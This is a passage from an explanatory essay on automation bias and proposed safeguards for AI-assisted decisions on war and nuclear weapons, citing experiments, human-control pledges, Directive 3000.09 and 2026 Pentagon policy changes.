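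These groups were small. Only 11 of Reichenbach's 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis, nine who had not experienced an earlier failure and two who had. Reichenbach admitted only students who had passed a skills test, which may help explain why so few followed the bad advice compared with Bahner's students.

Checking the evidence did not always help. Five of those 11 students had opened all the readings that contradicted the aid, but four of them seem not to have fully taken in what they saw. A rule requiring a leader to open an ambassador's dissenting report would not guarantee that the leader absorbed it.

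The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which affects experts and teams as well as novices. The experiments are consistent with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", because failure training reduced particular errors but not others. Officers who had trained on launches the system missed might check more carefully when their screens showed no launch, yet still believe a false launch warning, which is the error that makes a leader strike first.

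Bahner's students spent two four-hour sessions on the simulation. Few heads of government would give a training exercise that much time, so it is more practical to train their staff. Failure training might also go too far if people who have seen an AI fail stop listening to it, as some may have done in Burga's simulated nuclear warning.

### Changing when and how a leader sees advice

Leaders could write down their own judgement before they see the machine's forecast. If a leader records p = 0.30 and the forecast is then 0.05, the leader can see that the software alone has moved them from holding back to attacking. Everyone in the aircraft survey recorded their own judgement first, so the survey cannot show whether doing so helped.

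Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three designs meant to reduce over-reliance on AI, with 199 people making decisions about food. In one design, people decided before seeing the AI's answer. In the other two, they had to wait for the answer or ask for it. Together, the designs reduced over-reliance compared with just showing the AI's answer and an explanation. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and a president who finds a safeguard annoying can order staff to remove it. Writing down a first judgement could also entrench a bad one, because a leader who has recorded that a neighbouring country is bluffing may be more reluctant to accept software's evidence that it isn't.

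Software can also show how uncertain it is. If a forecast gives a range of 1% to 30% instead of a single figure of 5%, a leader with a threshold of 20% learns that better information could reverse the decision. Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that showing an AI's confidence in each prediction helped people judge when to trust it, but did not by itself make the decisions they reached with the AI more accurate. The confidence figure also has to be right, because the West Point cadets gave more weight to advice labelled as well tested even when it was no more accurate.

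Software could describe a situation without recommending what to do. In an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001), pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft used either an aid that told them where the ice was or one that also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong, but wrong recommendations did more harm. This account comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), which also reports an experiment with 56 students that found automation bias regardless of how much the aid did. Removing recommendations may therefore help, but the evidence is mixed, and a one-sided description can still imply a decision.

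A second system can expose the first one's mistakes if the two are independent. Suppose each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong about 1% of the time, but if half of each system's errors come from a shared source, both are wrong about 5% of the time. The cockpit studies tested a version of this safeguard by giving students gauges that were always right, but the students still followed the aid's wrong instructions. A second system would probably help more if a disagreement between the two stopped the briefing until someone had explained it, though this proposal lacks comparable evidence.

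The waiting design in the food experiment gives some support for a compulsory delay, but nobody in that study faced an enemy. A day's pause before the fleet sails for the island would give a late threat, and the assurance that goes with it, time to reach the leader. A pause would be useless against a missile already in flight. A government that waits alone risks losing to a rival that doesn't, so it would want the rival to accept the same rule and a way to verify compliance.

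### Proposals for decisions on war

Other safeguards in Erskine's collection are recommendations supported by argument. Benjamin Zala would let governments use AI-assisted warnings for purposes such as planning evasive manoeuvres, but not as grounds for a strike. Moving forces out of danger makes it safer to wait, though it may also frighten the opponent.

Jenny Davis wants the core decision-makers to be "experts-in-the-loop", meaning senior officers and intelligence specialists with some technical training. She thinks mainly technical skills are not enough for a decision about war. An expert on a neighbour's navy is more likely to notice when a forecast about it makes no sense, but evidence of automation bias among experts suggests that expertise is only a partial defence.

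Erskine recommends building reminders of a system's limits into its display. Bahner's failure-training study gives reason to doubt that reminders would be enough. Every student in it was warned that the system could fail, yet four in five of those who received only the warning overlooked the first fault the system missed. Neil Renic recommends deliberately leaving slack in decision-making so that people can adapt when something happens that the software can't handle. He also proposes using virtual reality to find the speed at which people can no longer reason about a decision or override the machine.

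A safeguard can increase trust in AI as well as limit it. In Erskine's collection, Paul Lushenko reports on a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, whose trust in AI depended partly on human oversight. If the label "human oversight" makes a leader trust a system more than the actual checking justifies, the safeguard adds to the overconfidence it was meant to reduce.

### Promises that a human will decide

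In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France committed to human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control those weapons. Neither statement is a treaty, and neither binds Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. According to Horowitz, the four governments have said they will not integrate AI into key decisions about nuclear weapons. That goes further than a promise of human control, since a human can control a decision and still rely on AI in making it.

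Suppose an AI warning raises a president's q from 0.50 to 0.70, above the preemption threshold of 0.60, and the president orders a first strike. If a different system had left q at 0.50, the president would have waited. Both outcomes are consistent with the promise, because a human decided in each case. The promise still has a real benefit, since it rules out a machine that launches by itself.

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the American government promised to keep a human in the loop at every step that matters for "informing and executing" a president's decisions about nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to advice. But requiring a human to be present does not ensure that they check the sources, see the contrary evidence or have time to think. A human was in the loop when an analyst at Special Operations Command turned a chatbot's error about a Chinese ship into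 an intelligence report.

Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) similarly argues that human control loses its clear meaning if decision-makers rely on AI assessments, or if AI has shortened the time to decide so much that they need it to keep up.

Pledges may also attract the states that need them least. Horowitz notes that a government unsure of its second-strike forces may refuse to give up automatic launch if it fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. He also suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the American–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. Governments would share information about such systems and, at least in peacetime, notify each other about them. This could help an opponent recognise that an incident was accidental. Opponents never recognised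 this in Payne's games because no model reported an accident.

### Directive 3000.09 and the 2026 changes

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that it does not cover systems that analyse intelligence, suggest targets or rank options, because policymakers assume that a human who receives advice still exercises judgement. They want the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement that uses such a system, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage, and readable records of how the system reached its output. They also mention that a team set up under the defence authorisation act for 2026 will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models.

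These changes would mostly affect targeting. They would not cover a president who asks a commercial chatbot about an invasion, and a Pentagon directive could not easily extend them to that conversation.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine without announcing it. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas in current practice a human initiates them. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the report. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is compatible with the doctrine only if AI-initiated actions do not count as critical decisions,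 or if monitoring counts as being in the loop.

A presidential memorandum in June then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That put the deadline in September, so the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe may have changed. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions, since people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. A new definition of weapons would not by itself cover advice from AI. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on plans for a new command that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

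The Nuclear Threat Initiative's proposal covers more of the advice that reaches a leader. It calls on every nuclear-armed state to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI, which are comprehensive, independent and periodic checks meant to make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The organisation warns that AI may undermine three assumptions that earlier reviews may have made: that systems behave largely as designed, that testing can validate them and that human judgement remains central.

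A review of an AI decision-support system could test whether threats and assurances reach the leader intact. Reviewers could enter a mock threat and a mock offer of restraint, check what appears in the final briefing, and repeat the test after each software update. Governments would probably allow only their own cleared staff to do this and keep the results secret, so an opponent would still not know whether its messages were reaching the leader.
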